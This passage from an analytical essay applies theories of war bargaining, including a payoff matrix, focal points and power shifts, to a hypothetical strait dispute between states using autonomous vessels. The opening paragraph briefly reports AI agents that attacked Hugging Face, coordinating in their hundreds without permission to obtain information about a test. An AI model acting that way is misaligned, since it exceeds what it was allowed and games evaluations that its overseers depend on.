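| Collective action | Only as its operator designed it | Not in ordinary use |

The agents that attacked Hugging Face came closer, since hundreds of them coordinated without permission, but they were trying to get information about a test, not to reach a settlement with anyone. Nobody in the strait can offer B's vessels a share of the islet in return for peace, so A has to bargain with B's government, which may not control the vessels.

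Goldstein's causes of war are more useful than his conditions suggest, because several come from features that machines already have. He expects humans and AIs to disagree about who would win, partly because test scores don't translate into a chance of victory and partly because AI systems behave unpredictably in new surroundings. Two states would have the same trouble judging each other's fleets. He also warns that sudden jumps in capability make bargains harder to keep, and software updates already pose that danger for A and B.

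His other cause is a shortage of focal points, obvious boundaries that, like Kahn's firebreaks, let enemies limit a war without discussing it. Schelling's examples include shorelines. Goldstein uses this game, with the row player's payoff first:

| | Total war | Limited war |
|---|---|---|
| Total war | 0.1, 0.1 | 0.3, 0 |
| Limited war | 0, 0.3 | 0.4, 0.4 |

Both sides prefer a limited war. But if a side expects the other to show restraint with probability q, its own restraint is worth 0.4q and total war is worth 0.1 + 0.2q, so restraint is the better choice only when q is above one half. A boundary that both sides recognise can give each side that confidence. It works best when each side can retaliate in kind, which is difficult for A if it loses an uncrewed boat and B has only crewed ones. Goldstein suggests publishing a "price list" of equivalent losses, an idea he takes from the physicist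 Leo Szilard. A and B could publish one for their vessels long before any machine has goals of its own.

His argument also has the first problem described in this section. He assumes that both sides are mostly rational, yet he expects people to overestimate their chances because they think of AIs as docile. That prediction may be good, but it comes from psychology, not from the bargaining model.

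### Which entries theory can fill

In A's threat model, general theories of war are most useful for the entries about governments. The entries about machines need measurements, which go out of date whenever the software changes.

| Entry | What general theory can supply | What needs evidence about the system |
|---|---|---|
| Incentives | Who gains from force, and what settlement each state might accept | Whether the software's objective rewards what its operator wants |
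| Warning signs | A coming shift in power, cheaper war, poorer information about a rival's arming, or a third party newly willing to fight | Changes in the vessels' behaviour after an update |
| Likelihood | Which situations are more dangerous than others | Error rates, measured separately for peace and crisis |
| Path to escalation | Why leaders might refuse to back down | What the software infers from jamming, a warning shot or a missing message |
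| Chance to intervene | Why a government might want to stop | Response times, and whether an order to hold fire gets through |

Suppose A's new fleet will arrive in April. Powell's theory gives the analyst a good reason to watch B most closely in March, when B has its last chance to fight on better terms. She can't use the theory to predict whether one of B's vessels will shoot at an A boat that drifts towards it with a broken rudder. A can test its own fleet for that mistake, but she has only past encounters from which to estimate how often B's fleet would make it. If none of them involved a drifting boat, she should use a wide range of error rates.
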